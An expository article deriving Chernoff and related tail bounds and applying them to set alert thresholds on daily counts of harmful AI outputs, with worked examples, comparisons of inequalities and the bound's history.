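# Chernoff bounds on the number of harmful outputs from an AI system, and their use in setting misuse alerts

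## Counting harmful outputs across many requests

A Chernoff bound is an upper limit on the probability that a sum of independent random quantities is far from its expected value. It is named after the statistician Herman Chernoff, who published a version of it in 1952, and computer scientists often use it to show that an algorithm that makes random choices rarely goes badly wrong. The number of harmful answers from a large AI system is a sum of the same sort. The system answers millions of requests a day. Nearly all the answers are harmless, but a few contain something the company running the system has tried to prevent, such as working instructions for a weapon. The company wants to know when there are too many harmful answers to be explained by chance.

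### Why rare failures become regular events

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the basic arithmetic in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If a million queries arrive each day and each has a one-in-a-million probability of producing a harmful output, the model produces one harmful output a day on average.

The daily count varies widely around that average. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of days have no harmful outputs, another 37% have exactly one, and about 8% have three or more. (The footnote confuses the average with the chance of at least one harmful output in a day, which is about 63%. The two are close only when the average is far below one.) So roughly once every twelve days, the operator of this hypothetical service would see a count at least three times the average, even though nothing had changed.

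People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell and colleagues note. At two billion queries a day, the same one-in-a-million probability gives 2,000 harmful outputs daily on average.

A harmful answer to a given question has a probability because a language model normally picks each word at random from a weighted list, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. To measure this effect, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions from a public benchmark called StrongREJECT to five small open models, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it chose at random and the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Microsoft's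 Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. These models are far weaker than the big commercial ones, so the percentages won't carry over, but commercial models also choose words at random, and for many questions the probability of a harmful answer is small but not zero.

### How often it happens in practice

The rate of one in a million was chosen to make the arithmetic easy. OpenAI published measured rates for its model GPT-5.4 in June 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The study took about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from two weeks in March and used a language model as an automated grader to label the last reply in each.

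The grader found 15.9 cases of "violent wrongdoing" per 100,000 replies, meaning that the model went along with a request about violent harm or a related crime. It also found 4.6 cases per 100,000 of extremism, which covers praise, propaganda, recruitment and practical help for extremist causes. A service that gave a million such replies a day should expect about 159 cases of violent wrongdoing and 46 of extremism daily.

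At these rates, some harmful outputs get out every day, so the operator has to ask how many. In the same study, the estimated extremism rate for GPT-5.2, the preceding model in the comparison, is 0.8 per 100,000, so on a million replies a day the change of model raised the expected number from 8 to 46. OpenAI made the March estimates part of a routine, estimating rates on production-like traffic again before it released GPT-5.5 and reporting them in that model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

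### An invented day of traffic

Requests differ enormously in risk, which an average like 4.6 per 100,000 does not show. A request for a lentil soup recipe will almost never get a harmful answer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and about 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A bad reply to these messages is both more likely and worse. OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty, and warns that error rates on those tests do not represent average traffic.

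The following example is invented, with round numbers, but it has this lopsided shape. A service receives three kinds of request in a day:

| Kind of request | Number in the day | Probability of a harmful output, each | Expected harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Borderline | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| All | 1,010,100 | | 50 |

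The last column is the second multiplied by the third, and its entries add up to 50 harmful outputs (10 + 10 + 30). That is about 5 per 100,000 requests across the whole day's traffic, close to the real extremism rate for GPT-5.4. The jailbreak attempts make up one request in ten thousand but contribute 60% of the total.

### The terms, one at a time

A *request* is one message that the model replies to, together with any earlier conversation. A user who asks for a poem and then asks for a shorter one has made two requests.

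A *harmful output* is a reply that breaks a rule the operator set in advance. Instructions for building a pipe bomb would count as one. Each reply must be classed as either harmful or not, even if it was first scored on a finer scale. In the StrongREJECT experiment, the judge scored each answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues treated 0.75 and above as harmful. The total doesn't reflect severity, since a nasty joke and a nerve-agent recipe each add one if the rule covers both. Operators should care about this difference, and they can keep separate totals for separate kinds of harm.

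A count of harmful outputs also doesn't record the user's intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "misuse" only for cases where the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A clumsy reply to a distressed teenager adds to the count because it is harmful, even though it involves no misuse. The count is therefore an indirect sign of misuse, and a better one for some categories of harmful output than for others.

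The yes-or-no judgement for request i is recorded by a *0/1 indicator variable*, X_i, which equals 1 if the request receives a harmful output and 0 if it doesn't. If request 17 gets a refusal, X_17 = 0.

The *harm probability* p_i is the probability that X_i equals 1. A jailbreak attempt with p_i = 0.3 would succeed about three times in ten if sent to the same model many times. If a service screens replies and the operator counts only those that reach users, p_i is the probability that the model produces a harmful reply and the screening lets it through.

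The sum of the indicators, S = X_1 + X_2 + … + X_n, is the *count* of harmful outputs among the n requests of the period. If 46 replies on Monday were harmful, then S = 46 for Monday.

The *expected count*, μ, is the average value of S over many days with the same requests and the same harm probabilities. It equals p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n, which is 50 in the example. This formula holds even when the outputs influence each other, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

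The usual measure of how far the count S strays from μ is the *variance*, the average squared distance between them. A single request has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and if the requests are independent, the variance of S is the sum of these. In the example, the ordinary and borderline requests contribute almost exactly 10 each and the jailbreak attempts contribute 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21, for a total of about 41. The square root, 6.4, is the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. About two days in three will have a count between 44 and 56.

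*Independence* means that learning the outcome of some requests does not change the probabilities for the others. For example, learning that one person's jailbreak attempt failed does not change the probability that a stranger's homework question gets a harmful reply. The figure of 41 depends on this assumption, although the formula for μ does not. Real traffic may violate it, since a hundred people may paste in the same jailbreak, which then works for most of them or for hardly any.

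A *tail probability* is the probability that the count is at or beyond some value far from its average. The upper tail probability is written P(S ≥ k). In the example, P(S ≥ 60) is about 7%.

When the number of harmful outputs reaches the *alert threshold* k, the operator raises an alert and somebody investigates. With k = 60, this happens on any day with 60 or more harmful outputs.

The *false-alarm probability* α is the probability that the count reaches the threshold when nothing has changed. It equals the tail probability at k, computed with the normal harm probabilities. If k = 60, α is about 7%, and investigators respond to a false alarm about once every two weeks. The example will use a more tolerable value, α = 0.001, which gives an average of one false alarm per thousand days, or about one every three years.

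### How far above 50?

On the invented day, then, how high must the count go before the operator should investigate?

An alert at 51 would go off by chance on nearly half of all days. An alert at 100, double the average, would practically never go off by chance, but it would miss many real increases in harmful outputs. If a better jailbreak starts to circulate and the hundred attempts now succeed six times in ten, the expected count rises from 50 to 80. Thirty more people a day then get what they were after, but the count still reaches 100 on only about two days in a thousand.

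The right threshold lies somewhere between, and it depends heavily on the expected count. If the average is one harmful output a day, the count will reach three or more by chance about once every twelve days. With an average of 50, the count is so unlikely to reach 150 by chance that no company should expect to see it happen. Large counts vary less, relative to their size, than small ones, so a rule such as "investigate when the number doubles" will be far too sensitive for rare harms and not nearly sensitive enough for common ones.

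A computer can calculate P(S ≥ k) exactly for the invented day because the table gives every harm probability. No real operator has such a table, but an operator may have a rough estimate of μ from past counts or from a study like OpenAI's. The simplest form of the Chernoff bound needs only μ and k, and it gives an upper bound on P(S ≥ k) that holds as long as the outputs are independent and μ is correct.

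### A count alert is not a filter

Most of the safeguards that AI companies describe for catching harmful outputs work on one exchange at a time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, describes classifiers, models trained or prompted to recognise particular violations, that run during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to generate malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. Such a classifier acts as a filter on single cases, so each error results in one needless refusal or one harmful reply reaching a user.

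An alert on the count doesn't block any harmful replies, because users have already received them by the time the total reaches the threshold. But it gives the operator information that no single reply contains. On the day of the better jailbreak, each of the 80 or so harmful outputs might look just like the 50 on an ordinary day, so a reviewer who read any one of them could not tell that anything had changed.

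The same goes for a filter that has stopped working properly, perhaps after an update. The filter won't flag the outputs it misses, but they will appear in the count if something else does the counting, such as a slower, more careful grader that reads stored conversations.

Companies also look at totals. Anthropic describes a second layer of monitoring that goes "beyond single prompts and individual accounts" to find out how common particular harms are, and its investigators compare signs of abuse, such as a spike in an account's activity, with typical patterns of use. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest restricting a user who often triggers the safety monitors. This also requires a count, over one user's requests instead of a whole day's traffic, and "often" needs a threshold as the daily total does.

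The "harm probability scores" produced by the classifiers that Shah and colleagues have in mind are different from the harm probability p_i. A classifier's score estimates how likely it is that a finished reply is harmful, whereas p_i is the probability, before the model has written anything, that its reply to request i will be harmful. A borderline request with p_i = 0.001 will get a harmless reply on average 999 times in a thousand, but a good classifier should give the rare harmful reply a score close to 1.

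## Deriving the Chernoff bound when every request has its own risk

Harmful outputs average 50 a day, and the operator wants a threshold that the count will reach by chance on at most one day in a thousand. Markov's inequality gives a crude answer from the average alone. A count that averages 50 can't reach 200 on more than a quarter of days, because those days alone would push the average above 50. In general, P(S ≥ k) ≤ μ/k, so the operator has to set k at 50,000 to bring the bound down to 0.001.

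An alert threshold of 50,000 is too high to be useful. It is that high because Markov's inequality has to hold for every service with the same average, even one that produces no harmful outputs for 999 days and 50,000 on the thousandth. Independent requests don't produce that pattern. The Chernoff bound is also derived from Markov's inequality, but it uses independence, which lowers the threshold from 50,000 to 79.

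### The derivation

We apply Markov's inequality to exp(θS) instead of S, where exp(x) means e^x and θ is any positive number. The value of exp(θS) starts each day at 1 and is multiplied by e^θ with every harmful output, so unusually bad days stand out far more than they do in the count S. If e^θ is 1.58, the value is about 9 billion on a day with 50 harmful outputs and about 5 quadrillion on a day with 79.

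The score reaches exp(θk) exactly when the count reaches k, so the two events have the same probability. Writing E[…] for an average over many days, Markov's inequality gives

P(S ≥ k) = P(exp(θS) ≥ exp(θk)) ≤ E[exp(θS)] / exp(θk).

Nothing so far depends on independence. The next job is to find the average score, E[exp(θS)]. Since S is a sum, exp(θS) is a product with one factor, exp(θX_i), for each request. **This is the step that needs independence:** the average of a product equals the product of the averages when the factors are independent, so

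E[exp(θS)] = E[exp(θX_1)] × E[exp(θX_2)] × … × E[exp(θX_n)].

Without independence, the final bound can be badly wrong. Suppose all 100 jailbreak attempts use the same prompt, which works for everyone on 30% of days and for no one on the rest. The expected count is still 50, but the count exceeds 79 on about 30% of days, while the bound gives a probability below 0.1%.

Each factor on the right is easy to work out. With probability p_i the output is harmful and the factor is e^θ; otherwise it is 1. The average is therefore

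E[exp(θX_i)] = (1 − p_i) + p_i e^θ = 1 + p_i(e^θ − 1).

With e^θ = 1.58, this comes to 1.174 for a jailbreak attempt and 1.0000058 for an ordinary request.

The product still contains a million separate harm probabilities, which no operator knows. To get rid of them, the derivation uses the fact that 1 + x is never more than exp(x), as Shiu (2021), in *Efficient Computation of Tight Approximations to Chernoff Bounds*, does for trials of unequal risk. Replacing each factor by exp(p_i(e^θ − 1)) can only make the product larger, and multiplying exponentials just adds up their exponents:

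E[exp(θS)] ≤ exp(p_1(e^θ − 1) + … + p_n(e^θ − 1)) = exp(μ(e^θ − 1)).

**From this line on, only μ remains.** The replacement makes the bound slightly looser, nearly all of it because of the jailbreak attempts, whose factors go up from 1.174 to 1.190. For an ordinary request the change is less than one part in ten billion. (An operator who did know every p_i could skip the replacement and use the full Chernoff bound, which is somewhat tighter.)

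Putting the pieces together gives

P(S ≥ k) ≤ exp(μ(e^θ − 1) − θk).

This holds for every positive θ, so the operator is free to pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives μe^θ = k, or θ = ln(k/μ), which is positive whenever k is above the expected count. Substituting it gives the mean-only Chernoff bound:

P(S ≥ k) ≤ exp(−μh), where h = (k/μ) ln(k/μ) − k/μ + 1.

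For k = 79 and μ = 50, the best growth factor e^θ is 79/50, which is where the 1.58 came from. The average score is then at most exp(50 × 0.58), or about 3.9 trillion, while a day with 79 harmful outputs has a score of about 4.9 quadrillion. Dividing the first by the second gives a bound of 0.0008. Another θ would give a valid but looser bound. For example, if the score doubled with each harmful output, the bound at 79 would be 0.0086, more than ten times as large.

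The bound needs only the total risk, even for traffic this lopsided, because for a given total, the product of the factors 1 + p_i(e^θ − 1) is largest when all the p_i are equal. Janson (1998), in *On Concentration of Probability*, points out that the bound for equal probabilities also holds for unequal ones with the same average. A bound that covers 50 expected harmful outputs spread evenly over 1,010,100 requests therefore also covers the invented day, when 30 of the 50 come from a hundred people.

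### Turning the bound into a threshold

The alert threshold is the smallest k at which the bound is at most α. No simple formula gives k, because it appears both inside and outside the logarithm, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. At k = 78 the bound is 0.00125, which is too high, and at k = 79 it is 0.00080. The operator should therefore investigate any day with 79 or more harmful outputs. If the requests are independent and μ really is 50, false alarms will occur less than once every 1,250 days on average.

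The same search shows how the threshold changes with the expected count:

| Expected count μ | Threshold at α = 0.001 | Threshold divided by μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.00 |
| 50 | 79 | 1.58 |
| 500 | 586 | 1.17 |

No fixed rule, such as investigating every doubling, therefore suits both rare and common harms.

Making false alarms much rarer raises the Chernoff threshold only a little. If the operator of the invented service wanted false alarms on at most one day in a million instead of one in a thousand, the threshold would rise from 79 to 92. Under Markov's inequality, it would rise from 50,000 to 50 million, which is more than the service's total number of requests.

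Textbooks often replace the bound by something easier to calculate with. These versions use δ, the fraction by which k exceeds μ, so that k = (1 + δ)μ. In this notation the exponent −μh becomes μ(δ − (1 + δ) ln(1 + δ)). Since ln(1 + δ) is at least 2δ/(2 + δ), a little algebra gives

P(S ≥ (1 + δ)μ) ≤ exp(−μδ²/(2 + δ)).

On the invented day this gives a threshold of 80. If δ is at most 1, then 2 + δ is at most 3, which leads to the still simpler

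P(S ≥ (1 + δ)μ) ≤ exp(−μδ²/3).

*Tail Bounds* (2026), a University of Washington computer science lecture, presents this version as the easiest to use. The bound gives a threshold of 83, four more than necessary. It also requires δ to be at most 1, so it doesn't work for rare harms. At α = 0.001, it can supply a threshold only if the expected count is at least about 21.

Shiu offers a better compromise, exp(−3μδ²/(6 + 2δ)), which is Janson's preferred form written differently. It is easy to solve for the threshold. With L = ln(1/α), the operator rounds up

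k = μ + L/3 + √(L²/9 + 2μL).

For α = 0.001, L is 6.908, and with μ = 50 the formula gives 78.7, so the threshold is 79, the same as from the exact search. The approximation also stays close to the original bound far out in the tail. Shiu gives an example with a million trials, each with probability 0.0002, so that μ = 200, and a tail probability of 2^−64, which is small enough for cryptography. Solving the original bound numerically gives a limit of 347, while the new approximation gives 348 and the older one, with 2 + δ, gives 357.

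### Counts that are too low

The same derivation works for unusually low counts. With a negative θ, the score exp(θS) is large when S is small, and every step goes through as before, because 1 + x ≤ exp(x) for negative x too. The result has the same h:

P(S ≤ k) ≤ exp(−μh), for k below μ.

The usual simplification is exp(−μδ²/2), where δ is now the fraction by which k falls short of μ.

On the invented day, as the count decreases, the lower-tail bound first drops below 0.001 at 26, where it is 0.0009. The simplified form doesn't drop below 0.001 until the count reaches 23. A count of 26 or fewer may be good news, but it could also mean that the grader has stopped recognising some harmful outputs, so it is worth checking too.

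### What other inequalities would give

The table lists the thresholds that several other well-known inequalities would give for the invented day at α = 0.001.

| Inequality | What the operator must know | Requires independence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | μ | No | 50,000 |
| Hoeffding (1963) | μ and the number of requests | Yes | 1,918 |
| Cantelli (one-sided Chebyshev) | μ and the variance | No | 253 |
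| Chernoff, simplified with 3 | μ | Yes | 83 |
| Chernoff, simplified with 2 + δ | μ | Yes | 80 |
| Chernoff, mean-only | μ | Yes | 79 |
| Bernstein | μ and the variance | Yes | 77 |

Hoeffding's inequality is widely used in statistics and computer science and requires independence, as the Chernoff bound does, but its threshold is surprisingly 24 times as high. The ordinary requests would have to become almost 190 times as dangerous before the expected count reached that threshold.

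The formula shows what goes wrong. For a sum of independent quantities that lie between a_i and b_i, MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the upper-tail bound as exp(−2t²/Σ(b_i − a_i)²), where t is the distance above the average. An output counts as either 0 or 1, so every range is 1 and the sum in the denominator is simply the number of requests:

P(S ≥ μ + t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n).

The right-hand side no longer contains the harm probabilities. A request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful output adds as much to n as one with a 1 in 2 chance.

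The individual risks disappear at the step where the Chernoff derivation calculated 1 + p_i(e^θ − 1). As *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (2025) explains, Hoeffding's proof subtracts the average, p_i, from each X_i and then bounds the average of exp(θ(X_i − p_i)) by exp(θ²/8), whatever p_i is. This is a good approximation for a fair coin. But with the θ used above, the exponent θ²/8 is more than 20,000 times larger than necessary for an ordinary request on the invented day, and the proof uses this bound a million times.

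In effect, Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much variation as 1,010,100 tosses of a fair coin would produce. The number of heads would have a standard deviation of about 500, compared with 6.4 for the number of harmful outputs.

This gives absurd results when traffic grows. Suppose the service gains ten million requests a day that carry no risk, so μ is still 50. Hoeffding's threshold rises from 1,918 to 6,217, although the distribution of the count hasn't changed. The Chernoff threshold stays at 79.

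Hoeffding's inequality still suits problems where the probabilities are unknown or not far from a half, such as opinion polls. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on the 1963 results until 1995. Hoeffding's paper also contains a sharper inequality that, unlike the simpler one, uses the average risk, and it gives 79 for the invented day. People who quote "Hoeffding's inequality" nearly always mean the simpler one.

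Cantelli's inequality uses the variance V, which is about 41 on the invented day:

P(S ≥ μ + t) ≤ V/(V + t²).

Cantelli's threshold of 253 is far lower than Hoeffding's but still more than three times the Chernoff threshold, because the bound shrinks roughly with the inverse square of the distance from the mean rather than exponentially. Its advantage is that it also holds for dependent outputs, but the operator would have to supply the right variance. The figure of 41 is the sum of the requests' individual variances, which assumes they are independent. If the hundred jailbreak attempts succeeded or failed together, the variance would be around 2,100 and Cantelli's threshold about 1,500.

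Bernstein's inequality does slightly better than the mean-only Chernoff bound. In *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (2019) it appears as a bound on an average; for a count it becomes

P(S ≥ μ + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2(V + t/3))).

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) introduces Bernstein's inequality as an improvement on Hoeffding's and notes that the gain is considerable when the probabilities are small. Bernstein's threshold of 77 is two below Chernoff's because it uses the variance of 41, while the mean-only bound in effect uses 50. An operator who doesn't know the variance can use μ instead, since p_i(1 − p_i) is never more than p_i. The formula then becomes the one that Janson and Shiu recommend, and the threshold rises to 79.

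When a service's risk comes mostly from very unlikely failures, V and μ are almost equal, so estimating the variance adds little. The variance makes a difference here only because the jailbreak attempts succeed so often.

### Where the bound came from

*A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (Chernoff, 1952) addresses a different problem, comparing statistical tests by how many observations one needs to match the error rates of another. To do this, Chernoff had to know how fast the probability of an error falls as observations accumulate. He found that rate using the smallest value, over all θ, of the same kind of exponential average as in the derivation above.

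Chernoff's colleague Herman Rubin found the short proof from Markov's inequality. In *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (1996), Chernoff told John Bather that he had worked hard on his own derivation when Rubin claimed that part of it could be much easier. Chernoff doubted this until Rubin showed him the proof. The result is now called the Chernoff bound, he said, "but it is certainly Rubin's". He thanked Rubin in a technical report but left the credit out of the published paper because the argument seemed so trivial, and he came to regret the omission. The Stanford Department of Statistics' *Remembering Herman Chernoff (1923–2026)* (2026) describes the bound as a standard tool in computer science and electrical engineering.

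Chernoff also told Bather that he had not known of earlier work by the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér. Cramér's 1938 paper, which Hugo Touchette translated as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018), came out of insurance mathematics. An insurer's total claims, like an AI operator's total of harmful outputs, are a sum of many separate risks. The normal curve approximates the probabilities of typical totals well, but Cramér needed to know how large its error was for the rare, very large totals that could hurt an insurer. He found how quickly the probability of such totals shrinks as the number of claims grows.

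The exponential method is older still. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) credits the first bounds of this type to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein in 1924 and remarks that "Bernstein inequalities" would be a better name for the whole family. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) gives an earlier date, 1911, citing the probabilist Yuri Prokhorov. Few people in the West could read Bernstein's work, which was in Russian and, according to *In praise (and search) of J. V. Uspensky* (2022), still hard to find in the United States in 1962.

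That year, George Bennett published a sharper version of Bernstein's inequality. Bennett's inequality also gives a threshold of 77 on the invented day, though it narrowly misses 76. Replacing the variance with μ in his formula gives exactly the mean-only Chernoff bound.

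## How close the bound comes to the true probability

The operator of the invented service investigates any day with 79 or more harmful outputs, because the mean-only Chernoff bound puts the probability of such a day below 0.001. If the outputs are independent and have the harm probabilities in the table, the true probability is about 0.000015, or one false alarm every 180 years. A threshold of 72 would also keep the false-alarm probability below 0.001, so the bound makes the threshold seven outputs higher than it needs to be.

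Part of this gap arises because the mean-only bound does not account for differences in risk between requests. The rest would remain even if every request carried the same risk.

### Unequal risks make the count steadier

One might expect a few very risky requests to make the count more erratic. Under independence they do the opposite. Adding up the variances of the requests, each p_i − p_i², gives

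variance of S = μ − Σp_i².

On the invented day, Σp_i² is 9.01, of which the hundred jailbreak attempts contribute 9 (100 × 0.3²). The variance is therefore about 41. It would be almost exactly 50 if all 1,010,100 requests shared the total risk equally.

As an extreme example, suppose fifty requests were certain to get a harmful output and the others had no risk. The expected count would still be 50, but the actual count would be 50 every day.

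If outputs are independent, the number of harmful ones follows a *Poisson-binomial distribution*, which reduces to the *binomial distribution* when all the p_i are equal. *The Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) gives the variance of the count as that of a binomial count with the same mean, minus Σ(p_i − p̄)², where p̄ is the average harm probability. For a given mean, the variance is therefore smaller when the p_i differ more from their average.

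Unequal risks also shrink the tail, which the smaller variance alone does not guarantee. Hoeffding (1956) proved in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* that, for any k at least one above the mean, P(S ≥ k) is no larger than for a binomial count with the same mean and number of requests. (This result is separate from his better-known 1963 inequality.) He also showed that unequal risks make the count more likely to fall in any given range around the mean. On the invented day, the count falls between 44 and 56 with probability 69%, compared with 64% if the risks were equal.

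This theorem gives the operator a better threshold without any new information. Imagine adding a billion requests with no risk to the day's traffic. The count stays the same, but the binomial count in Hoeffding's comparison now comes from far more requests, each with a far smaller probability. As the number of imaginary requests grows, that binomial distribution approaches the *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for the number of rare events in a period:

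P(count = k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

Tang and Tang use the same method, adding one riskless request at a time, to compare binomial distributions with each other. It follows that P(S ≥ k) is at most the Poisson tail with mean μ for every k ≥ μ + 1, however the risk is distributed among requests. A spreadsheet can calculate this tail, which gives a threshold of 74 when μ = 50. An operator who knows only μ and trusts the independence assumption can therefore use 74 instead of the Chernoff threshold of 79.

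*An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Le Cam, 1960) limits how far the Poisson distribution can be from the exact one. In the theorem's usual form, the Poisson and exact probabilities of any event, such as "the count is at least 74" or "the count is even", differ by at most Σp_i².

The short proof in *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) pairs each 0/1 indicator with a Poisson variable that has the same mean p_i. One can construct each pair so that its two variables differ with probability p_i(1 − e^(−p_i)), which is at most p_i². The sum of the indicators can differ from the sum of the Poisson variables only if at least one pair differs, and the probability of that is at most the sum of p_i² over all pairs.

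For the invented day, Le Cam's limit of 9.01 is useless, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. In 1984 Andrew Barbour and Peter Hall showed that the limit can be multiplied by (1 − e^(−μ))/μ, which reduces it to 0.18. The largest actual difference is about 0.05, and nearly all of it comes from the jailbreak attempts. For the ordinary and borderline requests alone, Σp_i² is 0.0101 and the sharper limit is 0.0005, so their count is practically Poisson.

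Even an error of 0.0005 would matter when the target false-alarm probability is 0.001, but Hoeffding's theorem guarantees that the error never makes the calculated probability too low.

### When the mix of requests varies

The variance of 41 assumes that exactly 100 jailbreak attempts arrive every day. Real traffic doesn't work like that.

Suppose instead that each of the day's 1,010,100 requests is an independent draw from one large population, in which about one request in ten thousand is a jailbreak attempt. Before anyone looks at a request, its harm probability is the population average, 50/1,010,100, or about 0.00005. This probability is the same for every request, so the number of harmful outputs is exactly binomial, and how unevenly risk is spread across requests no longer affects its distribution.

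The variance goes back up to 50 because the number of jailbreak attempts now varies too. That number has a variance of about 100, and each attempt adds 0.3 to the expected count of harmful outputs, so this variation adds 0.3² × 100 = 9 to the total variance. Unequal risks had lowered the variance by the same amount.

The threshold of 72 is then too low. A binomial count with mean 50 reaches 72 on about 0.2% of days, twice the rate the operator wanted. An operator who sets a threshold in advance for an average day should therefore use 74. A threshold of 72 suits an operator who estimates the risk of each request as it arrives and adjusts the threshold to the traffic, since they can tell from those estimates whether there were 80 jailbreak attempts that day or 120.

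### What the slack costs

Keeping the factors 1 + p_i(e^θ − 1), which the mean-only bound replaced, gives the full Chernoff bound:

P(S ≥ k) ≤ e^(−θk) × (1 + p_1(e^θ − 1)) × … × (1 + p_n(e^θ − 1)).

No formula gives the best θ directly, but a computer can solve

Σ p_i e^θ / (1 − p_i + p_i e^θ) = k.

On the invented day, the bound for k = 76 is smallest when e^θ is about 1.70, where it equals 0.0007. At k = 75 the smallest bound is 0.0012, so the threshold is 76.

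The next table compares four ways of setting the threshold at α = 0.001. The fourth column gives the real false-alarm probability on the invented day. The last column applies if the better jailbreak, which works six times in ten, is in circulation.

| Method | What the operator must know | Threshold | Real false-alarm probability | Chance of an alert with the better jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
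| Mean-only Chernoff | μ | 79 | 0.000015 | 59% |
| Full Chernoff | every p_i | 76 | 0.000085 | 75% |
| Exact Poisson | μ | 74 | 0.00025 | 84% |
| Exact Poisson-binomial | every p_i | 72 | 0.00068 | 90% |

At k = 79, the mean-only bound is 0.0008 and the Poisson tail is 0.000092, so the bound overstates the tail nearly ninefold. This raises the alert threshold by only five counts, from 74 to 79, because each additional count cuts the Poisson tail by more than a third. The increase still matters for detecting a real change, since a threshold of 79 misses the better jailbreak on two days in five, while a threshold of 74 misses it on one day in six.

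The exact Poisson tail does better here than the full Chernoff bound, even though it uses only μ and the full Chernoff bound uses a million harm probabilities. The full Chernoff bound would do better if more of the risk came from requests that were nearly certain to get a harmful output. If all the risk came from fifty requests that were certain to get one, the full Chernoff bound would give a threshold of 51, while the Poisson tail would still give 74.

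The slack changes with the size of the service:

| Expected count μ | Mean-only Chernoff threshold | Exact Poisson threshold | Bound divided by Poisson tail, at the Chernoff threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 79 | 74 | 8.6 |
| 5,000 | 5,266 | 5,221 | 9.8 |

For very rare harms, the Chernoff bound often gives the same alert threshold as the exact Poisson tail, because the threshold has to be a whole number. With μ = 0.5 and a limit of 0.001, both give a threshold of 5. The Poisson tail at 4 is 0.0018, which is too high, and the Chernoff bound at 5 is below 0.001.

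With μ = 5,000, the two thresholds differ by 45 counts, less than 1%. A better measure is the increase needed to trigger an alert, which is 5.3% under the Chernoff bound and 4.4% under the exact calculation. The Chernoff figure is about a fifth larger, and this ratio hardly changes as the service grows further. For large counts and α = 0.001, the Chernoff bound puts the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, while 3.09 would be enough.

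### The missing factor

Where does the factor of nine come from? Stirling's formula says that k! is close to √(2πk) × (k/e)^k. Substituting this into the Poisson formula gives

P(count = k) ≈ (mean-only Chernoff bound at k) / √(2πk).

For k = 79 the square root is 22.3. But the tail also includes 80, 81 and every higher count. Each is less likely than the one before by a factor of roughly μ/k, which is 0.63 here, so the whole tail is about 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7 times the probability of exactly 79. Combining the two steps,

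P(count ≥ k) ≈ (mean-only Chernoff bound at k) / ((1 − μ/k) √(2πk)).

The denominator is 8.2 and the true ratio is 8.6, so the correction is accurate to about 5% and can be computed in one line on a calculator.

R. R. Bahadur and R. Ranga Rao published a general correction of this type in 1960. For the full Chernoff bound, the correction is to divide by (1 − e^(−θ)) √(2πV), where V is the variance of the count when each p_i is replaced by p_i e^θ/(1 − p_i + p_i e^θ), the fraction from the equation for θ. On the invented day at k = 79, the full bound is 0.00013 and the divisor is 8.5, which gives 0.0000155. The exact probability is 0.0000149.

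Zhu, Li and Hayashi (2022), in *Nearly Tight Universal Bounds for the Binomial Tail Probabilities*, consider the missing factor a major drawback of the Chernoff bound because it can grow without limit. If k is always twice μ, for example, the factor grows with the square root of k. The factor stays bounded if an operator keeps the false-alarm probability fixed. As μ grows, the threshold k then moves closer to μ in relative terms, so the decrease in 1 − μ/k offsets the increase in √(2πk). At α = 0.001, the overstatement levels off at a factor of just under ten.

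For binomial counts, Zhu and colleagues give an upper and a lower bound on the tail probability that are always within a factor of 89/44 (about 2) of each other. These formulas are more complicated than the Chernoff bound but require no summation.

*Reverse Chernoff bounds* are lower limits on the tail, so they limit how far the Chernoff bound can exceed the true probability. *Lower bounds on binomial and Poisson tails* (Pelekis, 2017) quotes one of the best-known for a binomial count, which divides the Chernoff bound by √(8k(1 − k/n)). With a mean of 50 and k = 79, this gives 0.000032, so the binomial tail must lie between 0.000032 and 0.0008. Its actual value is 0.000092. At k = 70 the reverse bound is 0.0012, which rules out 70 as a threshold. From these two formulas alone, an operator can tell that the right threshold is between 71 and 79 when every output carries the same risk.

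Zhu and colleagues mention another reverse bound, which divides by n + 1 instead. With a million requests in a day, this bound gives almost no information about the true probability.

These lower limits hold only when the risks are equal. On the invented day, the true probability of 79 or more is 0.000015, which is below the lower limit of 0.000032. With unequal risks, no lower limit that depends only on μ can work, because fifty requests that are each certain to produce a harmful output also have μ = 50, and their count never reaches 51. The theory for unequal risks is therefore harder. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) had to develop new limits on Poisson-binomial tails for a problem about forecasting competitions in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*.

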